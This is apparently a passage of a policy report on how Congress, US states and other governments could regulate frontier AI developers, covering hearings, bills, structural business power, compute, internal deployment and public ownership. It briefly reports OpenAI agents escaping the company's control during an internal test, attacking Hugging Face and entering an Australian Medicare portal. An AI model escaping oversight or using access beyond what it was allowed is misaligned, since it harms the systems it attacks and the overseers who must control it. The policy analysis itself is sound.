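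These powers would have made a difference on August 10, 2026, when 19 House Democrats asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to arrange open hearings with Sam Altman and Dario Amodei (MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*). The same day, 29 members wrote to OpenAI about how it monitored its agents and whether the agents had evaded its controls, according to The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). As members of the minority, they could only ask, but in January, committees that Democrats control can schedule the hearings themselves and subpoena a witness who refuses to come. Altman and Amodei both live in the United States, so they could not avoid a congressional committee as easily as one in Canberra or London.

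Some Republicans also wanted action. Senator Josh Hawley began an investigation of OpenAI in September, and on September 15 ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to advance AI legislation quickly. The House was about to leave for the election campaign, and Johnson sent members home a day early, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

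Even the majority party can have trouble enforcing a subpoena. If an executive defied one, Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute, and a lawsuit to enforce it could take much of Congress's two-year term.

House Democrats' committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, including cases of models acting against their developers' intentions, the National Law Review reports. For now the developers can refuse. After January a committee could subpoena records of past incidents, but requiring companies to report new ones as they occur would normally take a statute. A company might still agree, since refusing could lead a committee to call its chief executive to testify. If it then reported incidents it would otherwise have kept to itself, Congress would have steered it without passing a law.

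### What needs 60 senators or the president

Passing a new law is much harder. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and Trump can veto any that pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill the president badly needs, such as one funding the government or the armed forces. He could still veto it, but he would have to give up or delay the rest of the bill.

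Democrats also disagree about what the law should do. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, has published a framework of six principles. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a liability bill, the CLAIM Act, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants a ban. The table sorts the main ideas by how they would work.

| Mechanism | Proposal | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
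| Safety standards | Cantwell's framework | Developers meet enforceable standards written by the standards agency NIST |
| Evaluation before release | Cantwell's framework | Independent auditors examine a model before the public gets it |
| Incident reporting | Cantwell's framework | Developers report incidents to the government |
| Liability | CLAIM Act (draft) | Developers are liable for harm their systems cause by acts that would be unlawful for a person |
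| Shutdown | Proposals including the AI Kill Switch Act | Developers keep the ability to stop their systems |
| Prohibition | Sanders's bill | Nobody may build superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence |

NIST already has people who test frontier models, so it is a sensible agency to write standards. But it belongs to the executive branch, so an administration that dislikes binding rules could write weak ones, or take years to write them, while formally obeying the law. Congress could reduce this risk by setting a deadline and a minimum standard in the statute itself.

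The Hugging Face attack shows a weakness in relying on evaluation before release, because the agents did the damage during an internal test, which can take place before a release audit begins. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes another proposal, continuous independent evaluation, which could cover internal tests if the evaluators had access to them.

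A kill switch would not have prevented the attack either, because OpenAI did not know during the escape that it had lost control. Shutdown rules therefore depend on monitoring, which, unlike owning a switch, costs money and slows work down.

Incident reporting also depends on monitoring, but a 48-hour limit would have helped in at least one case. OpenAI took at least 29 days to report the Medicare breach to Australia, so a limit that covered foreign victims would have brought the warning at least 27 days earlier. It would have made no difference in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI announced its role a day after discovering it.

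Hacking laws may not apply in California's lawsuit because OpenAI says it did not know what its agents were doing. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act addresses this gap by having courts ask whether the same conduct would have been unlawful if a person had done it. But many such laws depend on what the person knew or intended, so a court would still have to decide what knowledge and intent mean for an AI agent. Victims would also have to discover the harm and be willing to sue, and Hugging Face's new owner has little reason to sue.

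The Sanders bill would go furthest, because it would permanently forbid a technology that does not yet exist. To enforce the ban, officials would need a test they can apply before anyone builds the forbidden system. They could limit the computing power used in training or the use of AI to design its successors, but either limit would also stop some harmless research. If they waited until a model had clearly passed human ability, the ban might come too late.

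The National Law Review expects narrower bills, on children's online safety and chip exports, to have the best chance of becoming law, and says comprehensive legislation may have to wait for a major AI incident. Democrats may find more votes if they build on the legislative framework the White House published in March, which asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs and respect intellectual property. But none of those aims would have required OpenAI to monitor its agents, so a compromise could easily leave out frontier safety.

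### Closed forums and public hearings

The Senate has tried to prepare AI legislation before. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine "AI Insight Forums", closed to the public and the press, where senators met technology executives and other guests. Hickok and Rotenberg, who had asked him to open the meetings, say the resulting report emphasised new funding and contained little about safeguards. Several bipartisan bills later failed. Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away, but Hickok and Rotenberg think secrecy contributed, because nobody outside understood the proposals well enough to press for them.

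That is hard to establish, because committees also held public hearings in 2023, including one in May at which Altman asked senators to regulate his industry, and no general AI law followed. Publicity alone was evidently not enough, but public hearings, unlike most private briefings, leave a record that voters, journalists and attorneys general can compare with what a company later does. If an executive tells a committee that people watch every dangerous test and internal documents show otherwise, the company has a serious problem.

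Some matters need privacy, such as an unfixed security flaw in a hospital's network. Committees could hear those in closed session and question executives publicly about everything else. Hickok and Rotenberg want the next majority leader to commit to a timetable for legislation and to public hearings early in the new Congress, with workers, parents and independent scientists as witnesses. As of early December, Senate Democrats had not settled whether to create a new committee for AI.

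### The campaign for a freeze

In the first week of December, a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign with a budget of at least $1 million to halt all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good laws. He expects Republican resistance to regulation to collapse suddenly once it starts to weaken.

Irreplaceable takes the American nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s as its model. It drew about a million people to a rally in New York in June 1982, and most of the states that voted on a freeze that autumn supported it. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in 1983, but the Senate did not, and President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, easily won re-election the next year. In 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a whole class of missiles, though historians still argue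 about how much the movement contributed to the treaty. The precedent suggests that such a campaign can change the political mood without winning what it asks for.

Trump rejects both a freeze and most milder rules. In August he said lawmakers wanted to regulate the industry "out of business", according to The Jerusalem Post. In September he called fears about AI a "hoax" and argued that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies (MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*). He is partly right about authority, since his Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline in June. Those powers let officials intervene once they know of a problem, but they don't require developers to look for problems or report them.

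His argument about growth is stronger. AI investment has been the main driver of American growth, and voters cared most about the economy in November. If Congress halted frontier development and a recession followed, many of those voters would blame Congress. The argument is much weaker against audits or incident reports, which cost little compared with what the companies spend on data centres.

Trump also warns that restrictions would help China. The nuclear freeze campaign faced the same objection about the Soviet Union, and answered it by asking both countries to stop together, in a way each could verify. More than 1,100 technology employees, including Amodei, have signed a letter with a similar aim, urging the American government to support international efforts to develop tools for managing the pace of AI. Until such tools exist, Irreplaceable has to persuade Americans to accept the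 risk of stopping first, but the September CBS poll suggests that most of them want to stay ahead.

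## How control of compute, models and expertise decides what regulators can do

Each row of the table answers the same four questions about one of the seven cases.

| Case | Power used or threatened | Outside pressure | What the developer did because of it | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's restructuring | Charity law | Nonprofits, former staff, Musk | Accepted a duty to ignore profit on safety questions | Two attorneys general, without access to models |
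| California's lawsuit | Subpoena; general law | Current and former staff | Nothing clearly traceable yet | The state, through discovery |
| State laws | Legislation | Safety groups for, industry mostly against | Became bound by its own published framework | State offices, mainly from company reports |
| Europe and Australia | The AI Act; a parliamentary hearing | European companies, for delay | Answered questions | The AI Office; nobody in Australia |
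| Voluntary testing | None for access; export controls once | Little | Anthropic took two models offline under the export controls | Government testers, as far as developers allow |
| The Pentagon and Anthropic | Procurement; blacklisting | Former judges, officers and trade groups, for Anthropic | Dropped most limits on use, kept two | The Pentagon, which tested each version |
| The 2026 elections | Votes; subpoenas from January | Campaigners; super PACs on both sides | Nothing yet | Congressional committees, from January |

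Officials had some legal power in almost every case, but they usually had to rely on the developer for the facts. Developers control or rent most of what is needed to build or check frontier AI: computing power, electricity, models, expertise and capital. Governments also want the developers' investment, which can influence officials before anyone lobbies them.

### The theory of structural power

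The American political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the best-known account of this influence in *Politics and Markets* (1977). Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think* recounts that in the 1960s he had assumed no group had an exceptionally strong bargaining position in politics. He later decided that business did. Executives choose where to build, whom to hire and what to invest in, and everyone else depends on those choices. A government usually cannot order a company to invest, so it has to offer inducements such as low taxes or light regulation. Officials who don't may lose their own jobs when unemployment rises. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* illustrates it with Elon Musk's dealings with the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state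 where Tesla opened a factory.

Governments and AI developers depend on each other. A review of Lindblom's book in The New York Review of Books stresses his point that markets exist only under the protection of political authority. An AI developer needs courts to enforce its contracts and officials to approve its power lines, so how far a government can push back is an open question.

*Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (Przeworski and Wallerstein, 1988) uses a mathematical model to examine whether the state depends on capital. In the model, wage earners spend everything they earn, and all investment comes out of profits. The owners of capital divide their profits between spending and investment to get the best consumption over time, and they cannot move abroad. The government can tax them and give the money to wage earners.

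The result depends on what the government taxes. Suppose an owner has $100 of profit and can either spend it now or invest it and have $110 next year.

| Tax | If the owner spends now | If the owner invests and spends next year | Reward for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $110 | 10% |
| 50 per cent of all profits | $50 | $52.50 | 5% |
| 50 per cent of profits spent, with investment exempt | $50 | $55 | 10% |
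| The same tax, but starting next year | $100 | $55 | −45% |

A tax on all profits halves the reward for investing. A tax that exempts investment leaves the reward unchanged, because the owner pays the same rate whenever the spending happens. Przeworski and Wallerstein therefore concluded that the theory is false once the right taxes are in place, since a government can then redistribute almost as much as it likes without reducing investment. But the last row shows that investment falls between the tax's announcement and its start, because owners spend their money while it is still untaxed.

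Unlike this tax, safety rules usually make the investment itself more expensive. An audit, for example, adds to the cost of each new model, so the reassuring half of the result does not apply to safety rules. Anticipation still matters. A developer that expects strict rules next year might postpone a data centre until it knows the terms, or hurry to release a model before the rules begin.

Swank's *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations* looked for structural power in 16 rich democracies between 1965 and 1984. Low business investment was associated with cuts in company taxes, as the theory predicts, but the effect was small.

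### California's budget and its lawsuit

California depends heavily on the AI industry and is also suing one of its largest companies. In January 2026 Newsom's administration expected deficits of $2.9 billion in the coming year and $22 billion the year after. By May it projected neither, mainly because high earners were paying tax on stock market gains, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI boom helps erase California's multibillion-dollar budget deficit*. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026) put the growth in tax revenue at over 30 per cent in three years. Newsom used the money to delay large cuts to health care, as CalMatters' *Becerra faces a $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (2026) reports.

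The improvement may not last. On 18 November, two days after Bonta sued OpenAI, the Legislative Analyst's Office forecast a $2 billion deficit in the next governor's first budget and deficits of more than $15 billion a year after that. It expected these deficits even though revenue was running $11 billion above the June estimate. If share prices crash in 2027, the annual shortfall could exceed $30 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State analyst warns of devastating budget deficits in California* (2026).

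A simple version of Lindblom's theory predicts that a state in this position would leave OpenAI alone. The lawsuit counts against that version, but for several reasons Bonta could sue without putting much revenue at risk. Voters elect him separately from the governor, and he does not write the budget. He mainly wants OpenAI to secure and monitor its tests, which would cost far less than halting them. OpenAI has also promised him, with some qualifications, that it will stay in California.

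Little of the state's windfall comes directly from OpenAI. Stock pay at large technology companies supplied about 10 per cent of California's income tax withholding in 2025, up from just over 6 per cent three years earlier. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California's growing dependence on AI tax revenue creates budget volatility* (2026), the companies in that estimate include Apple, Google, Nvidia and Meta, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The lawsuit would endanger the budget mainly if it frightened investors in the whole industry.

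Newsom, who did have to balance the budget, acted more as Lindblom would expect when he vetoed SB 1047 and signed weaker laws. But he also convened the experts who now want compulsory audits and an emergency shutdown power, so fiscal dependence has not kept strong rules off the agenda.

California also came close to testing what Przeworski and Wallerstein said about anticipation. Proposition 40, on the November ballot, would have imposed a one-time 5 per cent wealth tax on people worth over $1 billion who lived in the state on 1 January 2026, ten months before the vote. The economists Joshua Rauh and Benjamin Jaros found that seven billionaires left before that date, taking about 30 per cent of the state's billionaire wealth with them. They estimated that the tax would raise about $30 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *California Voters Reject Prop 40 Billionaire Tax*. An earlier study they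 wrote with colleagues at the Hoover Institution estimated $40 billion.

Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026), in *California Billionaires*, estimated that the tax could raise about $100 billion and would do little damage to income tax revenue. They disclose that Saez had given unpaid advice on the tax's design. Zucman, who also helped shape it, argues that some of the people said to have left California, including Google co-founder Sergey Brin, were probably still residents for tax purposes on the cutoff date.

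The model is about investment, and a billionaire can change his address without moving his company, so even if all seven did leave, their investment may have stayed. Venture capital kept flowing to California's AI companies while the tax was pending. The departures are therefore better evidence that a tax on residents can lose taxpayers than that it drives away AI development.

California voters rejected Proposition 40, a one-time wealth tax on billionaires, by 52.8 to 47.2 per cent (Jefferson Public Radio, *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax*, 2026). They also narrowly approved a ban on future state taxes on financial assets. WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* notes that only another ballot measure can lift the ban, so the legislature has lost one way of taxing AI fortunes. Dolan and Iyer report in *California voters reject one-time wealth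 tax on billionaires* that technology executives had threatened to move their homes and even their businesses elsewhere. Such threats draw on structural power, but the tax's opponents evidently did not think that was enough, because they also outspent its supporters by ten to one.

### Who holds each capability

Nvidia designs most of the chips that frontier developers use. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Many developers rent computers containing these chips from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The US Commerce Department can restrict exports of the chips, including those made abroad with American technology, and the Dutch government can refuse ASML an export licence. These powers can restrict developers in other countries, but they don't help a state attorney general act against a Californian company, which can normally buy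 as many chips as it can afford.

Most people who can train or thoroughly test frontier models work for the companies that build them. A government can hire some of these people, as Britain did for its AI Security Institute, or make them testify. Expertise is probably the cheapest capability for a public body to acquire, since a few dozen specialists cost far less than a data centre. But the companies can hire them back at higher salaries, and the prospect of such an offer can lead to regulatory capture.

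**Capital.** Developers get their money from technology companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia, investment firms such as SoftBank, and customers. A public body has the most influence when a developer needs both new money and that body's approval at once, as the attorneys general found in 2025. OpenAI's planned share sale would involve the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator. OpenAI would have to describe its business risks to investors, who could sue if it misled them. These disclosures would mainly protect shareholders, so they might omit dangers to the public that did not threaten profits.

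### The Texas pause on grid approvals

Texas has unusual control over its electricity because most of the state is on its own grid, which has few links to the rest of the country, and federal regulators have little authority over it. A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, set conditions for new customers that want 75 megawatts or more. They must pay for a study of the connection, disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, and be able to cut their use in an emergency.

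In August 2026 Texas Governor Greg Abbott's administration paused grid approvals for new data centres. No developer can run its chips without electricity, so a complete pause could slow the industry more than any fine has. But this pause had exemptions, and the state kept issuing some data-centre permits for a while.

Even without exemptions, a halt to new approvals would leave existing data centres running, including the large site in Abilene where OpenAI began using computers in 2025. For example, a developer with 1,000 megawatts in operation and plans to add 500 in Texas within a year could lose a third of the capacity it expected to have, but it could still train models with the rest. It could also build in another state or generate its own power, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis, Tennessee.

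The pause also did not distinguish between careful and careless developers. A grid regulator judges a connection by its effect on the price and reliability of electricity, so it sees little difference between a data centre that stores hospital records and one that trains a dangerous model. The Texas legislature could change this by making safety reports a condition of connecting to the grid. Developers might then prefer a state that requires less of them, unless several states with spare electricity set the same condition.

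### Models that stay inside the company

Developers can use a model themselves for months before selling it, and they don't have to sell it at all. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the testing organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call this internal deployment, meaning that a system is available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the practice to grow because AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable workers, and a good enough model could do some of their work. A leading company would then extend its lead, and might sell less of its best technology to keep that advantage.

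Officials can see little of this from outside. A utility knows how much electricity a data centre uses, and satellite photographs show its size. Neither source reveals whether the chips are being used to answer customers, train a new model or run thousands of agents that write the company's software. Stix and colleagues add that internal models may have different safeguards and permissions from the public versions. The agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal was one such case.

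Suppose Halden AI, the imaginary company from earlier, finishes a model in January 2027, uses it to design a successor, and releases the first model in December. If Halden takes part in President Trump's voluntary scheme, officials get the model up to 30 days before other trusted partners do, perhaps in October. By then Halden would have been using it to design the successor for nine months. SB 53 requires quarterly summaries, but California would learn from them only what Halden chose to include.

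A lack of evidence often hinders regulators more than the wording of the law does. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that in most of them, "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release. They wrote before California passed SB 53, which explicitly covers internal use. In Europe, how far the AI Act applies before release is still disputed.

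Stix and colleagues want companies to test a model for deceptive behaviour before using it internally, limit who can use it and for what, and set up a board to oversee these decisions. They also want companies to share information about the model's abilities and safeguards with selected government agencies. In return, a government could offer energy or better security. That trade would suit a state like Texas, which can supply electricity but cannot inspect models. Developers could reasonably object that a detailed account of an unreleased model would be valuable to spies and competitors, so the agency receiving it would need good security.

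### Which powers work where

The same power can be strong or useless depending on who holds the capability.

| Who holds it | Powers that work best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic firms | Statutes, subpoenas, lawsuits, permits, contracts | The government also wants their investment |
| Foreign firms | Market access, conditions on local data centres, limits on chip exports | Officials cannot enter the laboratory or compel its executives to testify |
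| The state itself | Budgets, appointments, direct orders, legislative oversight | Secrecy, and officials who oversee their own government |
| Anyone who downloads the model | Prosecution of misuse, rules for the original developer and hosting sites, repair of vulnerable systems | Nobody can recall the copies |

One developer can fall into several rows. OpenAI is a domestic firm in California and a foreign one in Australia, which has to bargain with it over investment and market access. If an intelligence agency ran its own copy of an OpenAI model, a congressional committee could cut the agency's budget, but might need security clearances to find out what the copy was doing.

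A downloadable model comes with its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with enough chips, including a government tester, can run the model, study it or remove its safeguards. The European Commission could still order the developer to withdraw the model and fine the developer for refusing. But the order would not delete copies that people in and outside Europe had already saved.

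Controlling access to compute is still somewhat useful to regulators because the largest models need expensive hardware. A cloud company can refuse a customer it knows to be a criminal, and export controls can make it harder for a foreign developer to train the next version. Both measures become less useful as engineers make models cheaper to run.

### Whether steering the leaders prevents a capability or delays it

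The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models were downloadable and the leading American ones were not, so the estimate is also a rough measure of how far downloadable models trail closed ones.

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would withhold Mythos Preview. If a downloadable model matched it after the average gap, people could obtain similar abilities in about November 2026. The shortest and longest gaps give August 2026 and June 2027. On this estimate, withholding Mythos delayed wide access to its abilities but did not prevent it. Seven months is still long enough for software companies to repair many of the flaws such a model can find.

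The estimate is an imperfect forecast. It measures general ability, and hacking ability may spread faster or slower. Epoch could compare only models that outsiders can test, so the real gap is larger if American companies don't release their best ones. The gap also depends partly on what the leaders do. Some developers train their models on the answers of more advanced ones (distillation), so withholding a leading model can slow its followers too. If the leaders stopped developing new models, followers moving at their usual pace would catch up in roughly seven months.

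The gap hardly matters for other harms. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because of how OpenAI ran its tests, and a court order to secure those tests could prevent a similar attack by OpenAI regardless of what Chinese developers release. Steering the leading companies can prevent accidents in their own laboratories, but it can only delay misuse by outsiders, who will eventually have the same tools unless other governments also restrict their developers.

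### Public computing and public shares

Some proposals would change who holds the capabilities. SB 53 includes a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that researchers could use. A consortium must design the cluster and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, and the University of California is the preferred host. These provisions take effect only if the legislature funds them, which will be harder with deficits ahead.

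Even if it were well funded, CalCompute would be far smaller than the leading companies' data centres. Isambard-AI, the British public supercomputer that opened fully in 2025, has about 5,400 advanced Nvidia chips. xAI already had about 200,000 in Memphis early that year. A public cluster the size of Isambard-AI could not train a rival to the best models, but it could run downloadable ones and give university researchers and government testers practice in working with them. CalCompute would do more to build public expertise than to reduce the developers' control of computing power.

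A government can seek control of the companies themselves by owning shares in them. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a US Senate seat in November, has voiced support for a 50 per cent public stake in the largest AI companies, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally*. The OpenAI Foundation's 26 per cent stake was worth close to $200 billion in March 2026. At that valuation, buying half the company would cost about $385 billion, more than the $349 billion budget that Newsom proposed for the whole of California. Congress could order companies to issue the shares for nothing, but the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, so shareholders would sue.

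A government can get shares more cheaply when a company needs its help. In August 2025 the Trump administration took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in return for grants, most of which the government had already promised. *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, a proposal from the American advocacy group One Project, predicts that public stakes in AI companies will come about similarly, as a condition of a bailout. The crash that California's analysts fear could lead to such a bailout, although a government rescuing a company in a hurry might ask for little control.

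Owning half a company's shares is not the same as controlling its decisions. OpenAI's nonprofit owns 26 per cent of the company but appoints its whole board. In 2025 the US government acquired a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets it veto some decisions, such as moving the headquarters, without owning a large part of the company. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed wealth fund is meant to help workers through the transition and would not necessarily give the public any say over safety. One Project wants participatory institutions that are independent of any administration to hold governing shares.

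A large stake would also give the government a reason to tolerate risk. If a safety delay cost a company $1 billion in profit, a government that owned half its shares would lose $500 million. If a regulator fined the company $1 billion, the government would bear half of the fine as a shareholder. California's budget already depends on AI companies doing well, and a 50 per cent stake would tie a government's finances to them much more closely.

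### Nationalisation and its dangers

Under nationalisation the state would own a developer and choose its managers. The main advantage for oversight is that officials could inspect the developer's models, including unreleased ones, without needing a company's consent. Managers would also have less reason to rush a release to satisfy investors, although a government competing with another country might hurry them just as much. The state would still need the engineers, who could resign. It could not nationalise a developer based abroad, and it would gain no control over models that people had already downloaded.

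A state that owns developers may also regulate them badly. The US Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for developing atomic energy from 1946, and later had to both promote the civilian nuclear industry and regulate its safety. Critics accused it of neglecting safety, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave regulation to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A government could likewise have one agency own an AI developer and another inspect it. That would help, but both agencies might still answer to the same president, who might want the model released.

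Concentrated power is the more serious danger. A president who controlled the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and the most capable models would face fewer obstacles to spying on citizens or punishing opponents. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and take the government to court, but a president could replace the head of a state-owned developer who refused. The usual reply is that the alternative is rule by unelected executives. That is a good argument for some kind of public control, but a weaker one for giving the president control of the models as well as the army.

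One Project proposes that citizens chosen by lottery set the goals and limits, and that experts carry them out. Companies would find it harder to buy influence over such an assembly because its members would have no donors to please. But a legislature would have to create and fund the assembly, and a later one could abolish it. The assembly would also depend on its experts to know whether a developer was obeying the limits.

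Some socialists doubt that a change of owner would achieve much. The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* argues that plans to nationalise the leading firms treat the technology as neutral, when investors' interests have already shaped it, for example by favouring closed, general-purpose models accessed through a chat window. It suggests many municipal and cooperative projects instead, such as a city running open models for its schools and clinics under rules set by residents. This would spread power more widely than nationalisation, but the largest developers could carry on as before.

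A golden share limited to safety decisions might avoid some of these dangers. An independent regulator could hold the share, which would let it veto the release or internal use of a model. The share would carry no claim on profits, so the regulator would not lose money by vetoing a model. Courts could review its vetoes, and the company's own managers, not the president, would run the company. The regulator would still need its own engineers and access to unreleased models to know when to use the veto.
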